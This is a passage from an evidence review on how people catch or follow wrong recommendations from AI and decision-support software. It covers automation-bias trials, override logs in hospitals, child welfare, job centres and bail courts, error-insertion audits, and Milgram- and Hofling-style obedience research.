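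The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate the harm of wrong advice, because the AI was right in about half of the trials they cover. The modelled rates of 8.3% and 18.2% cover only trials with wrong advice and adjust for differences between the groups. These are still much lower than the rates among radiologists, perhaps because participants could check the easier aircraft directly against a guide.

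Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This is probably not a false-refusal rate, because the cadets' total likely includes those who agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to change their answer. That total was 229 rejections in 516 trials, and only about 258 of those trials would have included correct advice. If all 229 were refusals of correct advice, cadets would have rejected it almost nine times in ten. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether cadets wrongly refused correct advice more or less often than civilians did. Cadets changed their answers less often overall (6.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% for civilians), so some of their resistance to wrong advice may have been reluctance to change.

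The civilians also had more reason to take advice. They scored 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing loses little by following a machine. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores. They also adjusted for knowledge and experience of AI, and neither this background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. So although West Point teaches its cadets about AI, the results give little evidence that this teaching caused the difference. Military training in general, or the kind of student who applies to West Point, could explain it equally well.

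Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That might be true in the real army, if tested systems are more accurate. But in the experiment the researchers set the right and wrong answers at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the untested one, and the label made cadets more compliant without helping them spot errors.

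The two surveys were three years apart, which makes the comparison less certain. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, and the average person still knows little about AI. But ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and many people have since seen a fluent AI system make a mistake. Civilians surveyed in 2025 might have been warier than those surveyed in 2022, in which case part of the cadets' apparent advantage comes from the difference in survey dates.

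The cadets also faced no pressure from superiors, and they could overrule the AI by selecting the other of two options. An officer approving a strike, by contrast, may have superiors who want targets quickly, and may have to explain each delay. Kahn and colleagues add that military procedures could direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training junior officers to resist automation bias would not prevent the resulting mistakes, because those mistakes would come from the senior officers who wrote the procedures.

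### When expertise protects people

There is better evidence that experience in the task protects people against wrong AI advice than that courses on AI do, although the amount of protection varies widely. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest effect. In this study, 20 radiology residents reviewed 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, chose correctly in 90.7% of cases when the estimate was sound and 89.3% when it was wrong.

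The trainees resisted wrong advice almost completely, while the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues did not, probably because the trainees' errors were easier to notice. The residents read written descriptions of the images, so someone else had already done the difficult looking, and the wrong estimates were typically 41 percentage points away from the sound ones. A trained reader can see that a low risk estimate contradicts a description of an obviously dangerous lump. The advanced residents saw this and gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, whereas the junior residents gave them 3.

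Experience helped less in the study by Pesapane and colleagues, which used much subtler errors. When radiologists saw the altered ratings before deciding, without heatmaps, the least experienced followed 41.7% of them and the most experienced followed 30.0%. There were only two radiologists at each level, so the exact gap means little. Together, though, the studies suggest that expertise helps mainly by letting people recognise when advice conflicts with the evidence. A claims reviewer's twenty years of experience would therefore help much less if the physiotherapist's note were missing.

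Expertise may also weaken with disuse. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months after. The patients or the season may have differed, so the drop suggests but doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. If they did, experienced staff may slowly become less able to catch the AI's errors, which hospitals count on them to do.

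Knowledgeable people can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. Training physicians only to be more sceptical could make this problem worse.

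In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Courses on how language models fail may therefore address only part of the problem, because people also need practice in disagreeing with any confident adviser, human or AI.

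Pesapane suggests more specific training, in which radiologists would write one line each time they overruled the AI or accepted its answer over their own. After a year, the department would know where the tool fails on its patients. Unlike a general warning, this could teach staff which recommendations to doubt. None of these trials tested it, and the records would be useful only if someone later found out whether the radiologist or the AI had been right.

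### From test cases to patients

Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or similar structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. Such trials can exaggerate how often wrong advice leads to harm in practice. Participants know that no patient will suffer, so they may put in less effort, and they cannot examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. The researchers also choose errors meant to fool people.

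Other features of the trials make people look better at catching wrong advice than they would be in practice. The physicians in the 2025 trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, while the claims reviewer had one. Volunteers in a study of decision-making probably pay closer attention than someone near the end of a shift. When 30% or 50% of the advice is wrong, people have a good chance of noticing and becoming suspicious, but a reviewer who sees one harmful recommendation in a hundred gets far fewer reminders to be careful. These features and the earlier ones bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their relative size, so the percentages cannot simply be scaled to fit a real ward.

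Evidence from working clinics is limited, but it shows that clinicians there also follow some wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

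Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where clinicians used a language model. Reviewers judged that the model had given actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. That share is higher than the 36.1% in Pesapane and colleagues' study, though some clinicians may have been planning the same treatment anyway. The reviewers also found 118 visits in which the model's advice had fully removed an existing risk. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days.

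In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether doctors were copying an AI system's assessments by comparing the notes of doctors who had received the system's help with those of doctors who had not. They could not tell the notes apart, which suggests that doctors were not copying wholesale. This is weaker evidence that doctors would reject harmful advice, because they could accept an occasional bad recommendation without making the notes look different overall.

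Sánchez reports on the largest trial, which also had the most favourable results. In this Swedish trial of breast screening with nearly 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure of two readings. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. These findings are compatible with the poor results on wrong advice, because a tool that is usually right can improve the average even if radiologists rarely catch its mistakes. A hospital that had done nothing to help its radiologists disagree with the tool would see an equally good average.

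## Records of overrides in working systems

Hospitals and public agencies can also learn from real decisions, because their software often records how staff respond to its recommendations. An override log typically holds the recommendation, what the person did, and a reason typed or picked from a list. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a log of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts, but in nearly nine out of ten overrides their stated reason was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, not that they disagreed with the advice.

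### Reading an override rate

The rate in the log combines p, h and f from the decision model, applied here to wrong recommendations and overrides:

override rate = ph + (1 − p)f

The log supplies only the total, so very different workplaces can produce the same figure, as in these invented examples.

| Override rate | Wrong recommendations (p) | Wrong ones overridden (h) | Sound ones overridden (f) | Likely situation |
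|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 80% | 0.2% | Excellent advice, careful staff |
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 1% | No real review |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | Useless alerts, careful staff |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% | Staff dismiss alerts by habit |

To tell these situations apart, someone has to find out which recommendations were wrong. They can wait for the outcome, or ask an independent reviewer to judge the case without knowing what the first person did. The reviewer also needs a sample of accepted recommendations, because a harmful one that staff approved never appears among the overrides.

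### Drug and sepsis alerts

A doctor who receives a medication alert is in the opposite position to the claims reviewer, because the software recommends stopping and overriding it means going ahead with the prescription. The override is corrective if the alert was a false alarm, but detrimental if the alert was justified, because the medicine can then injure the patient.

Override rates for medication alerts are mostly high. A 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, gives rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023.

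Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts from a single year at a hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Many of the alerts were probably needless. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts.

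Judging by the details, the high override rate looks more like habit than good judgment. Prescribers accepted 1.2% of alerts about drugs that the patient had no record of taking, compared with 1.0% of alerts about drugs the patient had already taken. If they had been checking each chart, they would probably have accepted many more of the first kind. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. The most common reason in the log, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", is therefore weak evidence that anyone took precautions.

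Researchers call this habit alert fatigue. People see so many unhelpful alerts that they stop paying attention to the useful ones. The 2025 review cites research in which doctors paid less attention to each alert when they received more of them per patient visit. It also describes a hospital whose doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the hospital redesigned the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%, doctors accepted more of them.

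This improvement does not prove that the doctors became more attentive. If the hospital kept all the significant alerts, they rose from 8% to about 32% of the total. The acceptance rate of a doctor who always accepted significant alerts and dismissed the rest would have risen by the same amount, with no change in the doctor's behavior. To measure fatigue, the hospital would have to compare responses to the same kind of significant alert before and after the cut.

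Independent judgments of whether overrides were appropriate are older and less common than reports of override rates. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* describes a study in which Karen Nanji and colleagues found that staff overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts. The researchers classified about half of the overrides as appropriate. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a broad review of the evidence, concludes that the appropriateness of overrides depends largely on the type of alert. A hospital-wide average can therefore combine alerts that staff rightly ignore with alerts they should follow.

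The response also varies with how forcefully the software intervenes. At the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, 96.9% of prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts were intercepted, compared with 54.2% for warnings and 1.0% for reminders. The combined rate, 33%, is not close to any of the three. The levels covered different problems, so force alone may not explain the gap.

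Clinicians dismiss alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for different reasons. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment. They also dismissed alerts when they were busy with urgent care, were not on the patient's main team, or had colleagues who were already checking for sepsis. A log could count all of these dismissals as overrides, although only the first kind is a disagreement with the system.

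Repeated alerts add to the override count. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* found 895 alerts for 406 patients in a children's intensive care unit over three months, and 54% were repeats. Other alerts fire at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a prompt to verify a patient's home medicines that appears when a doctor opens the task before the pharmacist has finished, so the doctor is right to dismiss it.

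Even an alert that staff often dismiss may do some good. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found a 22% lower risk of death with electronic sepsis alerts, though other differences between the groups may explain part of this. The evidence for drug-interaction alerts is thinner. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* searched for controlled studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 and included only eight.

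### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers compare how staff responded to correct and incorrect recommendations. Call screeners there decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation. A screener could still close it, but only with a supervisor's approval.

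Because of the fault, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen was sometimes too high or too low, usually by a small amount. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones that screeners should have seen. Screeners overrode the mandatory label for investigation in 34% of all cases that had it, and in 43% of the cases that had it by mistake.

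That is a modest difference, and 43% is not quite a hit rate. A label counted as wrong if correct data would have produced a lower score, but some children with wrong labels may still have needed an investigation. Screeners could also have had good reasons to close a case with a correct label.

Screeners did better when the score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was an underestimate and about 30% if it was not. The outcomes support their judgment. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated referrals with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody visited the families whose referrals the screeners had closed, so these figures leave out any children the screeners missed.

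The screeners could have achieved this without noticing the fault. They had heard what the caller said, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. Anyone who judged from those sources would tend to worry more about a high-risk family, whatever its score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and experience probably helped, and ask whether staff who started after the score was introduced would do as well.

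The screen showed the score without explaining it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation could have exposed the fault, but could also have discouraged screeners from looking at the original records. The second possibility fits the experiments in which people who were given explanations opened fewer source documents.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. It calculated a score from the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which excluded them from most forms of help, and they had no right of appeal.

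Counsellors could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 ministry figure cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Later figures were higher but still below 4%. Counsellors evidently knew they could make changes, because 49.3% of them had done so at least once.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the low rate partly to the work a change involved. Counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile, but not to accept it. Typing the justification took time, and the ministry could inspect it. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), states that managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny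 from above.

Counsellors also had little time to find a reason for a change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Interviews that December averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Counsellors could skip questions if they thought they knew the answers, and the unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor ticked.

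The figure of 0.58% still understates counsellors' influence, because they could affect the profile through the answers they entered. If a counsellor changed an answer to get a different profile, the log recorded agreement with the software. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address. Some made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), from a Berlin research institute, reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, while many treated the computer's decision as final.

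It is also hard to say how many profiles the counsellors should have changed. The law did not define who belonged in each profile, and the ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a court ordered their release in 2016. The low rate is therefore evidence that the safeguard was obstructed, but it does not measure how many wrong decisions got through.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

People can override recommendations often and still do so poorly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommended release or detention based on the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations in 37,855 cases, including more than half of its recommendations to detain.

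Checking whether these overrides improved decisions is hard, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. The same problem would arise in the claims office. If the reviewer holds a case and the patient stays in the nursing facility, she never learns whether he would have been safe at home.

Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem by using the court's assignment of cases, which was close to random among the judges on a given shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a certain risk score, and their results show roughly what would happen if the algorithm released everyone below that score. The researchers extrapolated from these judges to estimate the algorithm's results at many cut-offs. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge would not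 look less accurate just for releasing more people.

On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among people released by 2.4 percentage points.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a manager could not have used the log to tell them apart. They differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime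 while on release.

The results depend on what counts as a good decision. The study uses the court's legal objective of preventing misconduct while releasing most defendants. An arrest is not proof of a crime, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. They also warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify which ones are good, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. An insurer would need a very large number of cases to rank its claims reviewers this way.

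### Information, effort and feedback

The share of overrides does not follow neatly from how hard it is to override.

| Recommendation | What staff could know that the software did not use | What an override required | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy alert | The patient had taken the drug before | A reason from a list | 98.9% |
| Mandatory investigation | The call and the correct records | A supervisor's approval | 34% |
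| Bail decision | Signs of mental illness, details of the charges | No particular reason | 18% |
| Polish profile | Circumstances missing from the questionnaire | A written justification | 0.58% |

The extra effort of overriding does not appear to be decisive, because the child-welfare screeners did not override far fewer labels than the judges, who could depart from the algorithm for any reason. The screeners had better information than the software and, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, time to inspect it. Polish counsellors could also learn things that the questionnaire left out, but they had only five minutes, and some had a manager who did not want changes. These settings differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one condition, but they suggest that a justification requirement is most harmful where people are short of time and support.

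Requiring a reason only for overrides also makes agreement the safer choice for the employee. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that judges have less to fear from a mistake when they can share the blame with an algorithm. Penalising overrides would strengthen the incentive to agree. The insurer could weaken it by asking reviewers for a short reason on a random sample of approvals as well as on holds, and by giving them time to write both.

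People also need to learn how their decisions turned out, but occasional dramatic news can mislead them. A bail judge may hear that a released defendant has committed a violent crime, but will never hear that a detained one would have caused no trouble. The insurer should send reviewers regular results for all their patients, whether they went home or stayed. It could also assign cases to reviewers at random to help estimate whether their holds were helping.

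### Inserting known errors into live work

Outcomes can take months to arrive, and some never do. An organisation can measure hit rates sooner by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong into normal work. Airports use a similar test, in which software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts. Unlike the planted-error trials with clinicians, these tests take place during ordinary shifts.

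The insurer could take a closed file in which a patient went home too early, change the names and dates, and put it in the reviewer's queue with the original recommendation. If she approves it, the software records a miss without acting on her approval. Soon afterwards, it tells her the case was a test, so she can see what she overlooked. The insurer also needs to insert closed files with sound recommendations, to measure how often she wrongly refuses.

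Such a test needs a fair number of inserted errors. If a reviewer's true hit rate is 80%, an estimate based on ten inserted errors would have a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. With fifty, the margin would fall to about 11 points. At one inserted error per hundred files and 300 files per shift, she would reach fifty in about 17 shifts.

The test could also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. If one real recommendation in a hundred is harmful, inserting one error per hundred doubles the number of errors she meets, and she may become more careful. She would then catch a larger share of the errors during the test than she usually does. Her extra care would distort the results of a short study, but it would be a benefit if the insurer ran the tests permanently.

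The main ethical limit is that nobody outside the test should bear its risks. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it would be unethical to run a randomised field trial of what happened in Allegheny County, where a wrong score could leave a child in danger or bring investigators to a family's door. Testing on closed files avoids that danger, but it still takes time away from current patients. It also suits paperwork much better than bedside care, where a nurse might act on a false alert before anyone could withdraw it.

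The insurer should also protect its staff by telling reviewers beforehand that some files will be tests, without saying which, and by not using the scores for discipline. A reviewer who could lose her job over a missed test would have a strong reason to hold every doubtful file. This would raise her hit rate, but patients and colleagues would have to deal with the needless holds.

Organisations can also learn from errors they did not plan. If the insurer stores every recommendation exactly as the reviewer saw it, along with the data behind it, it can recalculate the recommendations after discovering a fault and check which of the wrong ones she stopped. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such faults are fairly common, and that Allegheny County was unusual in its willingness to be open about one.

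## Experiments on obedience to people and to AI

The claims reviewer may read the physiotherapist's note, conclude that the man with the broken hip cannot safely go home on Friday, and still press "approve". A better display would not help, because she already has a reason to refuse. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since 1961, when Stanley Milgram of Yale University began testing how far people would go in hurting a stranger when a researcher told them to.

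### Milgram's experiments

*The Perils of Obedience* describes an experiment that Milgram presented to participants as a study of memory. He told each participant, the "teacher", to test a "learner" on word pairs and give him an electric shock for every mistake, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In the versions where participants could hear him, he grunted at 75 volts, demanded to leave at 150, screamed at 285 and soon afterwards fell silent. Whenever a teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Psychiatrists had predicted that about one person in a thousand would reach the highest switch.

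In the first version of Milgram's experiment, where the learner did not cry out, 26 of 40 people went up to the highest shock level. In a version where participants could hear him protest, 25 of 40 did. Milgram ran 23 versions, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the counts against his original data sheets.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner does not cry out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
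| Learner protests audibly | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter leaves the room but can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two fellow participants (actors) refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |

When the experimenter left the room, obedience fell by 40 percentage points compared with the version where the experimenter stayed. With 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 60 points, so the drop is real but its size is uncertain. The learner protested just as loudly in both versions, so the experimenter's absence made it easier for participants to act on the reason they already had to stop, without giving them a new one.

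Accounts differ on what happened when two experimenters disagreed. Milgram wrote that nobody gave a shock after the disagreement began, while Haslam and colleagues list 4 of 20 people as fully obedient. Haslam and colleagues counted the second of the session's two parts, because the first ended at 150 volts and did not give everyone a chance to defy the experimenter. By either account, obedience was far below the usual level. In another version, the experimenter told people to stop while the learner urged them to go on, and all 20 stopped.

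These results suggest that people find it easier to refuse when they can side with one authority against another. If a nurse with the same standing as the reviewer's manager says the patient should stay, the reviewer can hold the case without defying everyone above her.

The version with the highest obedience is also the one closest to the reviewer's job. Participants read out the word pairs while another person, who was actually an actor, pressed the switch. Afterwards they said the person at the switch was responsible. Similarly, the reviewer only approves a date, and somebody else stops the payments. But the actor went along with the experimenter, and his example may have made participants more likely to obey.

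Participants also obeyed less when they were closer to the victim. Obedience fell to 16 of 40 when the learner sat in the same room, to 12 of 40 when participants had to hold his hand to a metal plate, and to 3 of 20 when he was a friend or relative. The reviewer lacks this closeness, having never met the man with the broken hip.

### Criticisms and later versions

Milgram usually compared two small groups at a time, so some of the differences he found could be due to chance. When he ran one version twice with the same procedure but different actors, 26 of 40 people obeyed fully the first time and 20 of 40 the second. Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled 21 versions with 740 people to look for features that predicted obedience across all of them. Obedience fell when the experimenter was farther away, when experimenters disagreed with each other, and when fellow participants refused, and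 it rose when someone else operated the switch.

Pooling cannot correct for how Milgram ran the sessions. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted prompts, and many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. Both could have raised the 65% figure, since extra pressure keeps people going and someone who thinks the shocks are fake has little reason to stop. The differences between versions of the experiment are more trustworthy, but an experimenter on the telephone also had fewer chances to improvise. According to a psychology textbook published by Macmillan, researchers who examined Milgram's archive found that participants were more distressed, and the debriefing less thorough, than he had reported.

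Ethics committees would not allow the original experiment today. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* lists some substitutes, including a virtual-reality version and the "150-volt method", which ends the session around the point where the learner first demands to leave. The paper's own design has no cover story, and participants give real shocks to another person who knows what is happening.

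Jerry Burger's 2009 replication used the 150-volt method, and its participants were only slightly less obedient than Milgram's. Those who first saw another participant refuse obeyed about as often as those who did not. This is a reason not to rely on a single dissenting colleague, although Milgram used two dissenters and let the session run much longer.

Milgram's experiments measured how often people refuse orders they should refuse, but not how often they refuse orders they should follow, because every order to continue was one that participants should have refused. Both rates matter when designing a workplace, since someone who ignores all instructions as soon as the boss leaves the room would do well in this experiment but would be a poor nurse.

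### Two studies of nurses

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how Charles Hofling's team tested obedience on real hospital wards. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and asked each to give a patient 20 mg of Astroten, although the label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. Hospital rules prohibited telephone orders, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and none of the nurses had met Dr Smith. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form in ten minutes. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo, before an observer stopped them.

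In 1977 Rank and Jacobson published a similar study with a very different result.

| | Hofling and colleagues (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | Someone using the name of a real doctor they knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar, because the researchers had invented it | Valium, which the nurses knew well |
| Colleagues | Nobody at hand to ask | Nurses could consult each other |
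| Nurses ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Both studies were small, but chance cannot plausibly explain such a gap. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 77% to 100% for Hofling's nurses and 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's. Because the three changes happened at once, it is impossible to tell which made the difference. Knowing the drug would have given nurses a reason to doubt the order, and talking to colleagues could have given them either a reason or the confidence to act on it. The familiar name probably made refusal less likely, if nurses are more willing to trust a doctor they know.

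Interviews with Hofling's nurses suggest that obedience in Milgram's sense was only part of the problem. About half of those who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, so they saw no reason to refuse. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when anyone objected. A warning on the label could have helped the nurses who didn't notice the high dose, but those who noticed it and trusted the doctor would have needed something else, such as a pharmacist to call.

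Having colleagues nearby is not enough by itself to make people refuse an incorrect order. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 simulation in which 48 teams treated a child whose life was in danger, and an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order. Half of the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order if their members challenged each other poorly and if the actor behaved more hierarchically.

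Asking staff what they would do is a poor substitute for such tests. Hofling's team described the telephone call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. Most were students and none was under pressure, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between what staff say and what they do. Still, if an insurer's reviewers say in a survey that they would hold any unsafe discharge, that is weak evidence that they would.

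### Handing over responsibility or believing in the work

Milgram thought that people who obey come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. He called this the agentic state. Many of his participants still sweated, argued and laughed uncontrollably while they carried on, so the state does not make people indifferent. In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram also describes several "binding factors" that keep people from leaving, such as politeness, a promise to help and the awkwardness of walking out.

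*The Perils of Obedience* describes two people who illustrate the theory. After giving a 180-volt shock, a man it calls Fred Prozi asked who would take responsibility if anything happened to the learner. The experimenter said he would, and Prozi gave the next shock. He later asked for the same assurance and went on to 450 volts. A medical technician it calls Gretchen Brandt said she did not want to be responsible, and refused to go beyond 210 volts.

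The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have a different explanation, engaged followership, in which people continue because they identify with the project and believe that the harm serves a worthwhile purpose. *Shock Treatment* supports this with historical research on Nazi officials, including Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the extermination camps. These officials knew what they were doing, believed in it and showed initiative rather than following orders blindly.

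Milgram's transcripts give some support to this view. One obedient participant said afterwards that "in the interest of science, one goes through with it". Another apologised because the learner's refusal to answer had spoiled the experiment. Brandt stopped soon after the experimenter told her that she had no other choice, and she replied that they were there of their own free will. Her refusal fits this view because the bluntest order should have worked best if people were simply submitting to authority, though one refusal cannot establish that blunt orders fail.

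Haslam, Reicher and a colleague also asked social psychologists and students to read descriptions of 15 of Milgram's versions of the experiment and rate how strongly a participant would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where raters expected more identification with the experimenter. This fits engaged followership, but the raters were guessing at what participants felt. A participant who identifies with the experimenter may also be happy to leave the responsibility to him.

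Some evidence from nursing supports Milgram's side. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 nurses about doctors' orders that they had thought could harm a patient. According to JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, nurses who had defied such an order reported a stronger sense of personal responsibility than those who had obeyed. But the nurses were reporting from memory, and people who have refused an order may remember feeling more responsible than they did at the time. A recent experiment with Milgram's method, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, fits both accounts, because someone who has taught the learner may feel both more responsible for him and closer to him.

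The disagreement matters in the claims office because the two explanations call for different remedies. If Milgram is right, the insurer should make it hard for the reviewer to hand over responsibility. It could put her name on each decision, tell her that the system makes no decisions, and forbid managers to reassure staff that any blame will fall on the software. A legal duty to disobey harmful orders works similarly.

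A reviewer who believes in what she is doing would sign without hesitating. She may think that the system is accurate, that quick decisions keep premiums down for everyone, and that these benefits justify an occasional unsafe discharge. To influence her, the insurer would have to change what counts as doing the job well. Managers could count catching an unsafe discharge as a team success, and have the people who care for discharged patients talk to reviewers regularly. Until then, training her to speak up would do little, because she has no objection to raise.

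Both remedies have risks. Making the reviewer responsible without giving her time or a working "hold" button would only expose her to blame. A reviewer who identifies strongly with patients might hold nearly every case, which would raise the false-refusal rate along with the hit rate. The insurer could compare the remedies by giving one group of teams named decisions, a second the new definition of success, a third both and a fourth neither. It could measure both rates by inserting closed files with known outcomes into each team's work.

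### When an AI gives the order

An AI system cannot be embarrassed or offended, so the politeness that kept Milgram's participants obeying might be weaker toward one. In *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors* (2024), Lanz, Briker and Gerpott compared obedience to human and AI supervisors in four experiments with a total of 1,701 people. Participants consistently followed unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI, including in a final experiment with real incentives. The first experiment suggested that this was because of how much of a mind people think the supervisor has. The difference also depended on the employee's characteristics, such as age and a general tendency to comply without dissent.

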